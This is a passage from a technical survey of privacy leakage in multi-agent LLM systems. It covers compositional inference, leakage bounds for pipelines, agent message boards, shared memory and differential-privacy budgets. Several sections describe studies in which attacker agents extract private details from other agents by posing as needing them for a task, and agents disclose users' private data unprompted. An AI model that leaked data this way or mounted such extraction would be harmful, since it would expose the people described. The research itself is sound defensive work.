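Patil and colleagues conclude that pooled votes give the best balance, but their reported averages support this only for Gemini-2.5-pro. For GPT-5, the list and history did as well without voting (78.0 against 77.2). For Qwen3-32B, they report 78.7 for repeated votes, but the two figures it is based on average 77.3, which would put pooled votes slightly ahead. Most of these gaps are too small to matter, because with 119 scenarios chance could move an average by two or three points.

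A better argument for pooled votes is that they reduce usefulness the least. With all three models, they stopped at least 86% of the sensitive combinations, and harmless questioners succeeded slightly more often than under plain reasoning. In the Honolulu scenario, agents that guessed intent refused every question after the flight records. Agents that pooled votes also released the payment methods and refused only the names and approvals. The attacker still failed, because withholding a few pieces is enough to protect the conclusion.

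That advantage might not survive in a larger system, because a rule that lets any one vote block an answer gets stricter with every added voter. If five agents each wrongly object to 5% of harmless questions, independently of one another, together they will block about 23% of those questions. A plan that needs answers to three such questions would fail more than half the time.

All the defences except plain reasoning had the list of sensitive combinations. The prompt for pooled votes even includes an explanation that the questioner may have some of the listed items but not all. So the agents only had to notice when someone had nearly completed a known set. Writing the list is harder. Twenty columns of data make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and whoever judges them has to know what every column contains. One company could do this for its own agents, but perhaps nobody can if the agents belong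 to different companies. A list also can't cover a combination in which the missing piece is something the questioner already knows.

The history has a similar weakness, because it works only if the agents recognise the questioner. Two people could split the questions between them, as they could with a payroll database. As with query auditing, a refusal can also leak information, because it suggests that the questioner is close to learning something private.

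All this assumes the attacker can join the tables, which is easy when every agent uses the same customer numbers. If each agent used its own numbers, the attacker would have to match John's records by some other detail. The attack on Netflix's subscribers shows that this is often possible, but it takes more work and produces mistakes.

### Pipelines and the doubling bound

In a pipeline, one agent might interpret a request, a second reason about it and a third check the answer. Each may have its own private material, such as confidential instructions. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) study how much the final output reveals about all the agents' private material when each agent reveals only a little about its own.

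Agent i has a secret Sᵢ. It also receives the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁ and some other input Dᵢ, which may be public or relevant to the task. From these it produces its own output Oᵢ. Asif and Amiri measure leakage by mutual information, written I(O; S), which is the average number of bits that O reveals about S. It is zero if the two are independent. They assume that each agent keeps within a limit:

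I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ bᵢ

Asif and Amiri call the limit ε, but it caps an average, whereas the ε of differential privacy caps the worst case, so the letter b avoids confusion. For N agents with unrelated secrets, their theorem states that

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ b_N + 2b_(N−1) + 4b_(N−2) + … + 2^(N−1)b₁

If five agents each leak at most 0.1 bits, the final output could reveal up to 3.1 bits, although the individual limits add up to only 0.5. The first agent's leakage is multiplied by sixteen in the 3.1-bit total. Asif and Amiri infer that limits on individual agents are not enough, and that designers should set the strictest limits on the early agents.

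The doubling comes from the order in which the proof adds up the leaks. It starts with what the final output reveals about S₁, then adds what it reveals about S₂ to someone who already knows S₁, and so on. Knowing the earlier secrets can help someone interpret a later output. Suppose the first agent passes on its secret bit openly, and the second outputs the XOR of that bit and its own. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the second output reveals nothing about S₂ by itself, but it reveals S₂ completely to anyone who knows S₁. The proof accounts for this by adding everything the earlier agents leaked to each agent's own limit, so the running total at least doubles with every agent.

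In that example b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0, so the theorem allows 2 bits. But the final output is a single bit and can't reveal more than 1.

Counting from the other end seems to remove the doubling altogether. Split the total into what the final output reveals about the last agent's secret, and what it reveals about all the earlier secrets to someone who knows the last one:

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) = I(O_N; S_N) + I(O_N; S₁, …, S_(N−1) | S_N)

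The first term is at most b_N. For the second, suppose that the agents' other inputs are independent of one another and of the secrets. The last agent then knows about the earlier secrets only through O_(N−1). By a rule called the data-processing inequality, working on a message can't add information about where it came from. The second term is therefore at most I(O_(N−1); S₁, …, S_(N−1)), which is the total for a pipeline with one agent fewer. Repeating the step for each agent gives

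I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N

So the five agents leak at most 0.5 bits in total. Asif and Amiri use the same data-processing step in their proof to bound the extra term that causes the doubling. No tighter bound than the sum is possible, because a pipeline reaches it when every agent adds its own leak to the message and passes the rest on unchanged. The bound holds even if the secrets are related, as when several agents hold facts about the same person. An early leak counts at most once, like any other, so there is no special reason to be strictest with the first agent.

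The doubling bound holds only if the other inputs are independent, however. Suppose two agents receive the same random bit D. The first outputs the XOR of its secret S₁ and D, which on its own reveals nothing about S₁. The second XORs that output with D and so outputs S₁, which reveals nothing about its own secret, S₂. Both agents have a measured leakage of zero, so the doubling bound and the plain sum are also zero, yet the final output is the first agent's secret.

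On a strict reading, the theorem excludes this case, because its formal condition requires later outputs to depend on an agent's inputs only through what that agent passed on. But real agents often share inputs. A first agent might replace a patient's name with a random code, and a later agent with the same lookup table might put the name back. The per-agent test would miss this because it compares each output only with that agent's own secret.

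One remedy is to measure each agent's leakage for an observer who already has the shared input. In the XOR example, the first agent's limit would then have to be a full bit, and simply adding the agents' limits would be correct again.

The experiments do not test the bound. Asif and Amiri built pipelines of two to five agents from small open models and found that average leakage rose with length. For LLaMA-7B on medical exam questions, it rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. They take this as confirmation of the theorem, but they did not measure what the theorem predicts, which is how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together. Their average measures how much each agent's output reveals about its own secret, which the theorem takes as given. The longer pipelines also contained agents with different roles, so the increase may have more than one cause.

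Their training method, which penalises each agent for revealing its own secret, is still useful. With five agents, it cut average leakage from 1.05 to 0.14. An attacker who tried to infer an agent's secret from its output failed 70% of the time, up from 21%, while correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 87% to 81%. The secrets in this test were details such as private prompts and internal settings, not patients' details. If the agents share no hidden inputs, the plain sum implies that training each agent this way also limits what the whole pipeline reveals. But the method estimates leakage with a neural network that can miss some of it, so a low estimate does not prove that an agent is within its limit.

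### Agents that talk to one another

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a message board for AI agents, modelled on a real one called Moltbook. Each of the 2,533 agents had a profile of the fictional person it worked for, with about 97 details on matters such as health, money and employment. Over 25 simulated days the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, and roughly 2,500 disclosed something private, although nobody had asked the agents to do so. In one thread, a neutral opening post drew replies that named the agents' users and gave their ages, employers and health details. Later replies added family history.

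A reply leaked 12.8% of the time if the previous reply had leaked and 1.6% of the time if it hadn't, a pattern Priyanshu and colleagues call social contagion. The first rate is eight times the second, although the paper's introduction gives the factor as 5.1.

Some of the difference probably reflects where the replies appeared. More than 16% of posts leaked in a community for introductions, compared with under 2% in technical communities, so two leaking replies in a row are likely to come from a community where agents are talking about their users anyway. Suppose that 5% of replies are in communities with a 16% leak rate, that the other 95% leak about 1.05% of the time, and that agents ignore one another. The overall leak rate would then be 1.8%, as in the simulation. Replies would leak 7.7% of the time after a leaking reply and 1.7% after a clean one, or about four and a half times as often.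 Contagion may well account for the rest of the eightfold difference, but that figure doesn't measure contagion alone.

Priyanshu and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, with a single agent using a frozen copy of the board. They added popular posts about other users' private lives to some copies. An instruction not to disclose private information cut GPT-5's leaking posts from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. These totals combine the copies with and without the added posts, so they don't show how much those posts mattered either.

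All these leaks are direct disclosures. A judge model read each post separately, alongside the author's profile, and flagged any post that revealed something private. This method could not detect a secret that can be inferred only by combining several posts, so the exposure may be larger than the study suggests. For example, an agent might mention its user's profession in one post, a town in another and a child's school in a third. The account name links those posts, just as AOL's user numbers linked each person's searches.

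### Who can hear whom

How agents are connected also affects how much private information leaks between them. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a group a document containing personal details and had another agent try to extract them by asking for information as though the shared task required it. The groups had four to six agents, connected in six different ways. After up to ten rounds of messages, the researchers counted how many of the details the attacker had obtained.

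With six agents based on Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker recovered 25.3% of the details when every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. Distance from the agent with the document mattered even more than the shape of the network. When that agent was at one end of the chain, its immediate neighbour recovered 21.8% of the details, and agents further along recovered 13.5%, 6.4%, 3.5% and 1.3%. Each further step cut leakage by roughly half, presumably because every agent in between had to repeat a detail to pass it on. Most leakage happened in the first two or three rounds. GPT-4o leaked much less, around 2% to 5%, and the differences between network shapes were small compared with the variation between runs.

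This is a direct disclosure that spreads, since one agent had the whole document from the start, but the results may still be relevant to composition. In a star, where every message passes through a central agent, an attacker at the centre recovered 26.0% of an outer agent's details, and an attacker at another outer point recovered 12.8%. An attacker would need both halves of a secret split between two outer agents. If the halves leaked independently at those rates, the central agent would obtain both 6.8% of the time and an outer agent 1.6% of the time, so the central agent's advantage would grow from about twofold to about fourfold. Liu and colleagues recommend restricting hubs, and that advice probably applies more strongly to compositional leaks.

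Placing an intermediary between agents protects a secret only if the agents have to pass it on themselves. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran the same 485 work scenarios with two software frameworks for connecting agents. In a seven-agent hierarchy built with AutoGen, where agents send one another messages, a secret reached an unauthorized agent in 34.0% of runs when such an agent was directly connected to the discloser, and in 2.8% when the secret had to pass through an intermediary. With LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%, so the intermediary gave no protection. LangGraph keeps a shared record that later agents can read, which would explain the difference, though Ogundoyin and Ikram note that scheduling and other features may also contribute.

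They also found that adding agents affects who learns a secret much more than whether anyone does. However the agents were arranged, 60.6% to 62.8% of scenarios involved at least one unauthorised disclosure. But in about half of the seven-agent hierarchy scenarios, the secret reached an agent that was not in the original two-agent version.

A shared memory has the same effect as LangGraph's record. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) builds 265 workplace scenarios in which several employees use one system of agents. It marks whether the task requires each fact and which employees may know it. To schedule a meeting, for instance, a colleague's agent needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that they have a medical appointment.

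Dividing the data among separate agents reduced leakage, partly because the agents shared less information overall. The table shows results for three recent models, all given a strong privacy instruction. The middle column gives the share of unsuitable facts that appeared in at least one of three runs, and the last column gives the share of required facts that the system collected.

| Model and arrangement | Unsuitable facts shared | Required facts collected |
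|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, one agent with all the data | 40.3% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, separate agents in direct contact | 11.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent with all the data | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, separate agents in direct contact | 9.2% | 53.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one agent with all the data | 19.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, separate agents in direct contact | 11.9% | 69.4% |

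Gupta and colleagues then gave the separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents private memories and a shared one. The agents collected 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed and sent fewer unsuitable facts in their messages, but most leaks now occurred in the memory. Depending on the privacy instruction, an employee's agent could access 35.6% to 50.0% of the facts that the employee should not have seen, compared with 14.9% to 28.0% without memory.

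The judges in this study looked for particular facts in particular places, so the disclosures they found were also direct. Still, a shared memory is a likely place for composition, because it gathers pieces from many conversations and every agent can read all of them.

### A search for composition in ordinary work

Of these conversation studies, only Ogundoyin and Ikram's looked specifically for secrets that could be inferred by combining what different agents know. They took 172,949 pairs of agents in which neither had a given secret, pooled what the two had seen, and had a language model try to work the secret out. The model flagged 503 pairs. When they checked these by hand, 443 contained no evidence of the true answer, and in the other 60 one agent had the secret word for word after all. They found no confirmed case of reconstruction, either in these pairs or when they combined the two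 channels in each of 3,195 pairs, such as an agent's messages and its logs. They describe the leakage in their scenarios as "direct and propagative".

This need not contradict Patil and colleagues, whose attacker usually succeeded against plain reasoning, because they split every secret on purpose and made sure that the pieces fitted together. Ogundoyin and Ikram tracked a single protected item in each scenario, often an item such as an account number, a date of birth or a salary, and nobody had divided it among the agents. Two agents that both lack an account number can rarely deduce it from what they do have. By contrast, everyday details can support a conclusion such as "this employee is looking for another job", which has no field of its own in any database.

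The number of pairs also makes the result look firmer than it is, because they all come from the same 485 scenarios, run in different arrangements. Finding no case in 485 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked by hand only the pairs the model flagged, so they would not have noticed a reconstruction the model missed. They also did not pool the views of three or more agents. They accept that other scenarios or strategies might give a different result.

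Because they found only direct disclosures, they designed a filter for those. It looks for protected values in a message, checks whether the recipient may have each one, and disguises or removes the rest. The filter reduced the share of unauthorised disclosures that got through from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of the permitted ones. Deleting every sensitive value would have preserved only 20.5%. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values the filter had failed to detect. Even with perfect detection, it would not protect John, because it checks each value separately. If the questioner is allowed to see customer names, purchases and insurance claims, the filter will pass all three.

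## Limiting total disclosure across outputs and agents

A filter of that kind cannot protect John because it keeps no record of earlier outputs. To limit total disclosure, someone has to record how much each output could reveal. Differential privacy provides a way to measure this, since the epsilons of separate outputs add up to a bound on the total. It does not determine which outputs should be counted together, or who should keep the record when the agents have different owners.

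### What to count, and about whom

The count must include everything an observer can see, which may be more than the answers. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, tested a common arrangement in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document and a large model in the cloud receives the question but not the document. To save time, the small model drafts the next few words, and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. The researchers hid a random six-digit code in each document and asked for it. No answer contained the code, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in drafts that the cloud model rejected.

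Suppose a hospital, a pharmacy, an insurer, an employer and a bank each run an agent that answers questions about Alice with added noise. Each operator limits its agent to a total ε of 1 about her, and none knows of the others. If someone questions all five agents, the total ε is 5, so the answers may multiply the odds that person assigns to a fact about Alice by up to e^5, or about 148. If they start with a probability of one in a thousand, a single agent can raise it to at most 0.27%, but the five together can raise it to 13% even though every operator stayed within its limit.

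This worst case is plausible. An agent with an ε of 1 might answer a yes-or-no question by randomised response and be right 73% of the time. All five agents are then right 21% of the time, and when they are, the odds move by the full factor of 148.

An operator can keep the account in different ways:

| One account for each | What it limits | How the real total can exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | What one agent reveals to everybody | Other agents hold data on the same person |
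| Questioner | What one registered user learns | Users pool their answers or open several accounts |
| Person described | What all participating agents reveal about that person | Some agents do not take part |

A separate account for each questioner is the easiest kind to defeat. If the pharmacy's agent allows each user an ε of 1 about Alice, ten colleagues who share their answers have a total of 10, as does one person with ten logins. The combined answers could then change the odds of a guess about Alice by a factor of up to about 22,000. A per-questioner account makes sense where false identities are hard to get and a contract forbids sharing, as with researchers whom a statistical agency has approved. It also prevents a user who wastes an allowance from using up anyone else's.

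Only a privacy budget for each person, shared across all agents, limits the total disclosed about Alice. If her total ε is 1, five agents can have 0.2 each, and each must add five times as much noise as it would with an ε of 1. The extra noise makes their outputs less accurate, but it is needed for a guarantee that most people would assume they already had.

### Filters and odometers

The usual composition theorems require the analyst to fix the number of outputs and the ε of each one before starting. An agent often can't do this, because it decides what to ask next, and how precisely, after seeing the last answer. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for this situation. A privacy filter stops the process before an output would push the privacy loss above a preset total. A privacy odometer has no preset total, but reports an upper bound on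 the privacy loss so far after each output.

Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition works for both. An agent that uses 0.1, then 0.3, then 0.05 has used 0.45 in total, even if it chose each amount after seeing the previous answer. The smaller totals from advanced composition are harder to carry over because they rely on some outputs pointing away from the truth and partly cancelling the others. This is very likely at any moment fixed in advance, but a questioner who can stop at any time can keep going until chance has pushed the loss unusually high.

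Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, showed that a filter can nevertheless be about as generous as advanced composition. Their filter adds up the squares of the epsilons, including that of the next output. If the sum is s, the process may continue as long as

√(2s × ln(1/δ)) + s/2 ≤ the preset total

With a preset total of 3 and δ at 10^−5, s can reach 0.347. Suppose an analyst asks 20 questions with ε at 0.1, which brings s to 0.2, and then accepts less accurate answers with ε at 0.05. Each further answer adds 0.0025 to s, so the filter allows another 58, whereas simply adding up the ε values would have allowed 20 more.

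An odometer must meet a stricter requirement than a filter, because its bound has to hold at every moment and not only at the end. Rogers and colleagues proved that in some cases no odometer can match the best filter. The bound from their own odometer exceeds the advanced composition formula by a factor of at most √(log log n) for a database of n people, ignoring constants, which is about 1.6 for a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues built tighter odometers, including one that matches advanced composition at a single moment chosen beforehand.

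A filter suits an operator who has promised a limit on privacy loss, while an odometer suits a decision that needs a certain accuracy however much privacy is lost, such as choosing the dose of a drug. Lahjouji and Colaco describe the latter as the utility-first approach, in which the analyst sets the accuracy and the system reaches it with as little privacy loss as it can. The odometer then shows the total loss, but nobody can take back the answers if it was too high.

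Like a simulatable auditor, a filter decides whether to refuse without looking at the data, so its refusals reveal nothing new about the data. But if several questioners share a filter, one who is refused learns that others have been asking about the same person.

### Questions interleaved among several systems

An agent can question several systems at once. It might use an answer from the pharmacy's system to choose a question for the insurer's, then return to the pharmacy's. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, studied whether the usual totals for privacy loss still hold in this case, partly because different organisations may run such systems on data about the same people. The answer was not obvious, because some cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing when run one at a time do reveal something when an attacker runs several together and mixes the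 messages.

Vadhan and Wang proved that the epsilons still add. Suppose two datasets differ only in Alice's record, and a system with a given ε holds one of them. A program can imitate the system through a conversation of any length using only its own coin tosses and a single noisy bit. The bit indicates which dataset the system holds, and it is correct with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Someone who questions five systems, each with an ε of 1, therefore gets at most five bits that are each correct 73% of the time, whatever the order of the questions.

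This proof covers systems without a δ, the small probability that the cap fails. For systems with one, Vadhan and Wang could show only that five systems with an ε of 1 have a total δ of at most 86 times the δ of each, whereas simple addition would give 5 times. They left open whether interleaving actually weakens the privacy guarantee. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) addresses that question, and *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) states that the best bound for systems questioned one after another also holds when the questions are interleaved. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) covers questioners who also choose the epsilons as they go.

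The total of 5 is therefore valid even if the five operators in Alice's case don't coordinate, but they would need to coordinate to get a smaller total.

The theorems assume that each system has its own randomness and that the systems don't communicate with one another. Agents that read a common memory may break the second assumption. If they exchange only answers that already contain noise, this adds no disclosure, because further processing can't reveal more about the records than those answers already do. If one agent passes its raw records to another, the second agent's limit has to cover those records too.

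### Adding noise once and reusing it

Repeated questions weaken privacy when each answer comes with fresh noise, because an attacker can average the noise away. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents RootGuard, a system that avoids this for an agent that sends its user's medical measurements to an outside service. The agent adds noise to each measurement once, stores the result, and answers every later request from the stored values, including requests for something calculated from them. Those later answers are post-processing of the stored values, so they disclose nothing more about the measurements.

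The team tested this with eight medical formulas, using data from a US health survey on 200 patients per formula. An attacker asked for the same measurement several times, received it once more with the final request for a diagnosis, and combined all the answers into a best estimate. The table shows that estimate's average error as a percentage of the measurement.

| Extra requests | Fresh noise each time | Stored noisy value |
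|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% |

The paper's introduction gives the fall in error with fresh noise as 21.8% to 6.2%, which doesn't match these results but is about the same in proportion. Averaging explains the size of the fall, since seventeen readings should cut a single reading's error by a factor of about √17, or 4.1, and 22.4% divided by 4.1 is 5.4%. With stored values, sixteen requests gave the attacker no more information than one.

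Values calculated from other values cause a similar problem. Suppose a patient is 1.80 m tall and weighs 80 kg, which gives a body mass index (BMI) of 24.7. The agent sends a noisy height of 1.70 m and a noisy weight of 86 kg. If it then adds separate noise to the true BMI, it might send 25. But a person of 1.70 m and 86 kg would have a BMI of 29.8, so the attacker can tell that the height is probably too low, the weight too high, or both. RootGuard would calculate the BMI from the noisy height and weight and send 29.8, from which the attacker learns nothing new because they could have calculated it themselves.

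Some formulas increase the disclosure by magnifying differences. Anshumaan and colleagues give the example of a service that asks for a measurement x between 1 and 100 and also for 1/x. Moving x from 1 to 2 covers only 1% of its range, so noise scaled to that range hides the change well. The same move takes 1/x from 1 to 0.5, which is half of its range, and noise on the same relative scale hardly hides that change. Near x = 1, the separate release of 1/x is about 100 times as revealing as its ε indicates. BMI magnifies differences only slightly, so the main danger there is the extra reading.

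With ε at 0.1, the medical index calculated with RootGuard was off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% for fresh noise. The comparison assumes that the user can use a total of t × ε when a service makes t requests, and RootGuard uses all of it at the start. For a formula with two measurements and five requests, RootGuard divides 0.5 between two stored values, an average of 0.25 each, while the fresh-noise method adds noise at 0.1 every time. RootGuard's values are therefore more accurate partly because they contain less noise. Dividing the total evenly among the measurements reduced the error to 11.4%, and giving more to those that affect the formula most reduced it to 7.8%.

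This is fair if the service makes all the requests, since fresh noise then reveals just as much in total as RootGuard. If an honest service requests each of the two measurements only once, fresh noise uses a privacy budget of 0.2, while RootGuard still uses 0.5. The comparison also calculates the index for fresh noise from only the latest readings, although the service could average them with the earlier ones, as the attacker does. RootGuard's privacy advantage comes from storing the values, so it holds whatever the total and however the index is calculated.

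The ε here also gives weaker protection than in ordinary differential privacy, because RootGuard uses a version in which the cap on the odds loosens as two values get further apart. It divides each measurement's range into about 1,000 steps and applies the ε to each step. With ε at 0.1, two glucose levels a tenth of the range apart can differ in likelihood by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An attacker may therefore easily learn whether a patient's glucose is normal or very high, but not its exact level. Anshumaan and colleagues also state a limit on an attacker's advantage in telling two patients' values apart, on a scale where 1 means certainty. Their formula never gives less than 1, so it doesn't restrict that advantage, and the user's protection comes from the post-processing guarantee.

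In a trial with a real language model as the user's agent, the results were close to those of the simulation. The calculated index was off by 7.6% with RootGuard and 22.2% with fresh noise. The system has to identify which values are sensitive, and the tests assumed that it always did so correctly. They covered only numbers and one user at a time. Because the noise is stored, an error that pushes a patient over the threshold for a diagnosis will remain if the question is asked again. When the patient has a new blood test, the agent has to add new noise, which uses more of the privacy budget.

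### Points for files, noise for documents and memories

Agents also reveal things that aren't measurements. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a cloud model plan work on private files without reading them. Software on the user's machine replaces each file with a short description, such as "code file" and "authentication module", and lists its links to other files. Every detail shown to the cloud model adds points to that file's total: 0.5 for the kind of file, 2 for its role and 3 for each link. When the total reaches the file's limit, the software withholds further details.

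These details work like quasi-identifiers. An attacker choosing among 15 known candidate files picked the right one 33.5% of the time when given only the kind of file, 78.6% when also given its role, and 94.1% when given the full description, compared with about 7% for guessing. Yu and colleagues ran this test without the points limit, so it shows why some limit is needed, but not how well theirs works.

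In a test of how long the points last, a single task used 61% of the allowance on average. When the system carried its running totals across 58 tasks, it used up the allowance in all ten types of work and excluded eight items entirely. Average plan quality fell only slightly, from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for coding, where tasks kept returning to the same files, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520.

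Yu and colleagues present the points as a practical rule rather than "a full information-theoretic guarantee". Two of the proofs in their appendix assume that each detail counts for at least as many points as the natural logarithm of the number of values it can take. The kind of file can take six values, so it would have to count for 1.8 points, and even a detail with two possible values would need 0.69. The default of 0.5 points is too low for those proofs to apply. The limit also applies to each item separately, so it can miss a secret revealed by combining the descriptions of two files.

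Lahjouji and Colaco's survey covers methods with a proved bound on privacy loss for agents that search a private document collection. One method divides the documents among many copies of a model, and each copy votes for the next word of the answer. The system adds noise to the vote counts and uses the word with the highest noisy count. Changing one document can change only one copy's vote, so each word has a finite ε. The total grows quickly with length, and by simple addition a 100-word answer with an ε of 0.05 per word has a total ε of 5.

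The alternative is to generate a synthetic collection once, with differential privacy, and let agents search it any number of times. This applies RootGuard's idea to documents. With either method, an agent can learn which side effects many patients report but not when Alice's next appointment is, because that depends on a single document and the noise is meant to hide the influence of any single document.

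When an assistant's memory stores a fact in several places, the ε of a single record understates the risk to that fact, as it does for a patient with repeated hospital visits. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that remembers a medical restriction and uses it to book an appointment. The company hosting the memory may see the assistant look up the restriction, and the booking service sees the time the assistant chooses. The restriction may also have shaped a summary or a revised set of instructions.

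Lin and colleagues show that one privacy bound can cover both a limited number of noisy memory reads and a differentially private revision of the instructions. For example, 20 reads at an ε of 0.05 and one revision at an ε of 1 would total an ε of 2. The bound fails as soon as the assistant uses the raw memory to act, which it probably must do to book a suitable time. Deleting the restriction afterwards doesn't restore the privacy budget, because the booking service already has the result.

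### Free text and company secrets

Most of what agents reveal is ordinary text, and the secret may not belong to any one person. If 200 documents mention a planned takeover, a guarantee that hides any one of them leaves the plan visible in the other 199. If the company treated all its files as a single record, the guarantee would cover the plan, but the noise would have to hide everything else in the files too.

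Lin and colleagues mention a framework called Pufferfish that lets the designer specify which secret to protect. It limits how much the outputs could differ depending on whether the company plans the takeover. The designer needs a model of what the documents would look like in each case, and the guarantee depends on that model being right.

The most promising response is ADLER, a system that Yuan and colleagues designed after finding the leak through rejected drafts. The cloud model again sees only the public part of a request, and sends the user's device its probabilities for each next word. The device shifts these probabilities towards words that the private document supports, picks a word, and sends back only the text of the answer so far. It also keeps a running total, which increases according to the size of each shift. When the total reaches a limit, the device stops shifting the probabilities,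 and the rest of the answer depends only on the public part.

Disclosure is measured in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. Yuan and colleagues proved that, on average, the cloud obtains no more information about the document than the limit allows, whatever the cloud does. The guarantee covers the whole document, whether its secrets concern a person or a corporate takeover. Unlike differential privacy, it doesn't depend on dividing the document into records.

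A limit of 4 nats caps the cloud's chance of guessing a six-digit code at 34%. Because the limit applies only on average, a system that gave away the whole code a third of the time and nothing otherwise would roughly satisfy it. The limits also add up over several answers about the same document. By the same formula, two answers at 4 nats each raise the cap to 63%, and three raise it to 89%. Four answers allow 16 nats, more than the code contains, so the limit no longer guarantees any protection. To keep the chance at one in a thousand, the total for all answers would have to be 0.006 nats.

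Limits that strict leave little room for a useful answer. Yuan and colleagues tested the system on school maths problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Cloud model without the numbers | 2% |
| Small model on the device, alone | 41% |
| ADLER, limit of 16 nats | 2% |
| ADLER, limit of 64 nats | 53% |
| ADLER, no limit (72 nats on average) | 83% |
| Cloud model writes a program, device runs it | 69% |
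| Cloud model sees everything | 92% |

Maths is an unfavourable case because a worked solution repeats the private numbers at every step. For questions about documents, half of the answers used 10 nats or less, and a limit of 16 barely affected their quality. Under the theorem, 16 nats is still enough to reveal a six-digit code, though no answer in the hidden-code test did so at that limit.

In the program method, the cloud model writes a program with placeholders for the numbers, and the device fills in the numbers and runs the program without sending anything back. This method does better than ADLER with a 64-nat limit and reveals nothing beyond the masked problem. Tasks that can be divided this way need no disclosure budget, but reading a patient's letters and judging what matters in them is harder to divide.

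These systems differ in what their limits establish:

| System | Kind of limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| RootGuard | Proved | Listed numbers, with weaker protection for values far apart |
| Private retrieval or synthetic documents | Proved | One document, or one person's documents if the designer groups them |
| Noisy memory reads | Proved | The reads, but not actions that use the raw memory |
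| ADLER | Proved, on average | A whole private document, but not the timing of messages |
| PlanTwin | Score | The details disclosed about each file |

### When the budget runs out

A disclosure budget only works if it can run out, so a system that enforces one must eventually refuse questions or give worse answers. When users start to complain about this, the operator will be tempted to raise the limit.

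An operator can make a privacy budget last longer by repeating stored answers, which uses none of it, and by using a filter like that of Whitehouse and colleagues, which allows more answers within a fixed total than simple addition does. The operator can also renew the budget at intervals. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for privacy budgets on the web, sets a limit for each device and period of time. Renewal suits facts that lose their importance, such as which adverts someone saw last week, but it protects lasting facts poorly. If Alice's budget is an ε of 1 a month, answers about a chronic illness can reach a total ε of 12 after a year, and the cap on the odds is then about 163,000.

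A hostile or careless agent can also use up a shared budget. If five agents share one budget for Alice, one of them can use all of it on the first day and leave nothing for her doctor's agent. Reserving an equal share for each agent prevents this. But if only two of the five ever need their shares, three-fifths of the budget goes unused and those two have added more noise than necessary.

### Different owners and the shared ledger

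Fixed shares are also the simplest way to limit a total when the agents have different owners. If Alice's limit is 1 and there are five agents, each owner can keep to 0.2 without telling the others anything. Concurrent composition guarantees that the total stays within 1, even if someone questions all five at once. However, somebody has to know how many agents there are. A sixth agent with the same share raises the total to 1.2, and an agent whose owner doesn't know about the scheme may have no finite ε.

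The count is easier to enforce if all the data leave from one place. *Big Bird* puts a global limit on what all websites together can learn about a device in each period, so the websites don't have to trust one another or cooperate. When several of them need reports based on the same event, the device can reuse its result and count it against the limit only once. RootGuard also releases data from one place, the user's own agent, so two services that secretly compare their data find that they hold identical noisy values. This approach is the strongest answer to the problem of different owners, and it works well for data that start on Alice's phone, but it doesn't protect records that the hospital, the pharmacy and the bank already hold.

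Those organisations could instead use information-flow control, which gives each value a label that stays with it as agents copy and combine it. A policy determines where data with that label may go. A rule could let an agent use Alice's purchases and her insurance claims separately but block any output derived from both. Lahjouji and Colaco found that this was the only method in their survey that addressed both compositional leaks and inferences that build up over a session. It works on exact data and free text, where ε doesn't help. But someone has to foresee the dangerous combinations, and the labels protect Alice only as long as every recipient's software obeys them. They also can't stop a person who reads two separate answers from connecting them.

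If the owners want to use a common budget more flexibly than fixed shares allow, they need a shared ledger. To calculate the total, the ledger needs only a code for the person and the ε of each output, not the questions or answers. Even so, an entry from a cancer clinic would suggest a good deal about Alice. The owners must also agree on a code for her, which an attacker could use to join their tables.

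Cryptography can hide much of this. With secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the ledger that is meaningless on its own, and together they calculate whether a charge fits the budget. No server sees an entry unless the servers collude. However, as Lin and colleagues note, such methods hide the inputs but not what the permitted outputs reveal. Here the output is a yes or a no, so the employer's agent could make requests of 0.01 until one was refused and learn how much of Alice's budget other agents had already used. If her budget has suddenly run low, the employer could infer that she may have been seeing a lot of doctors.

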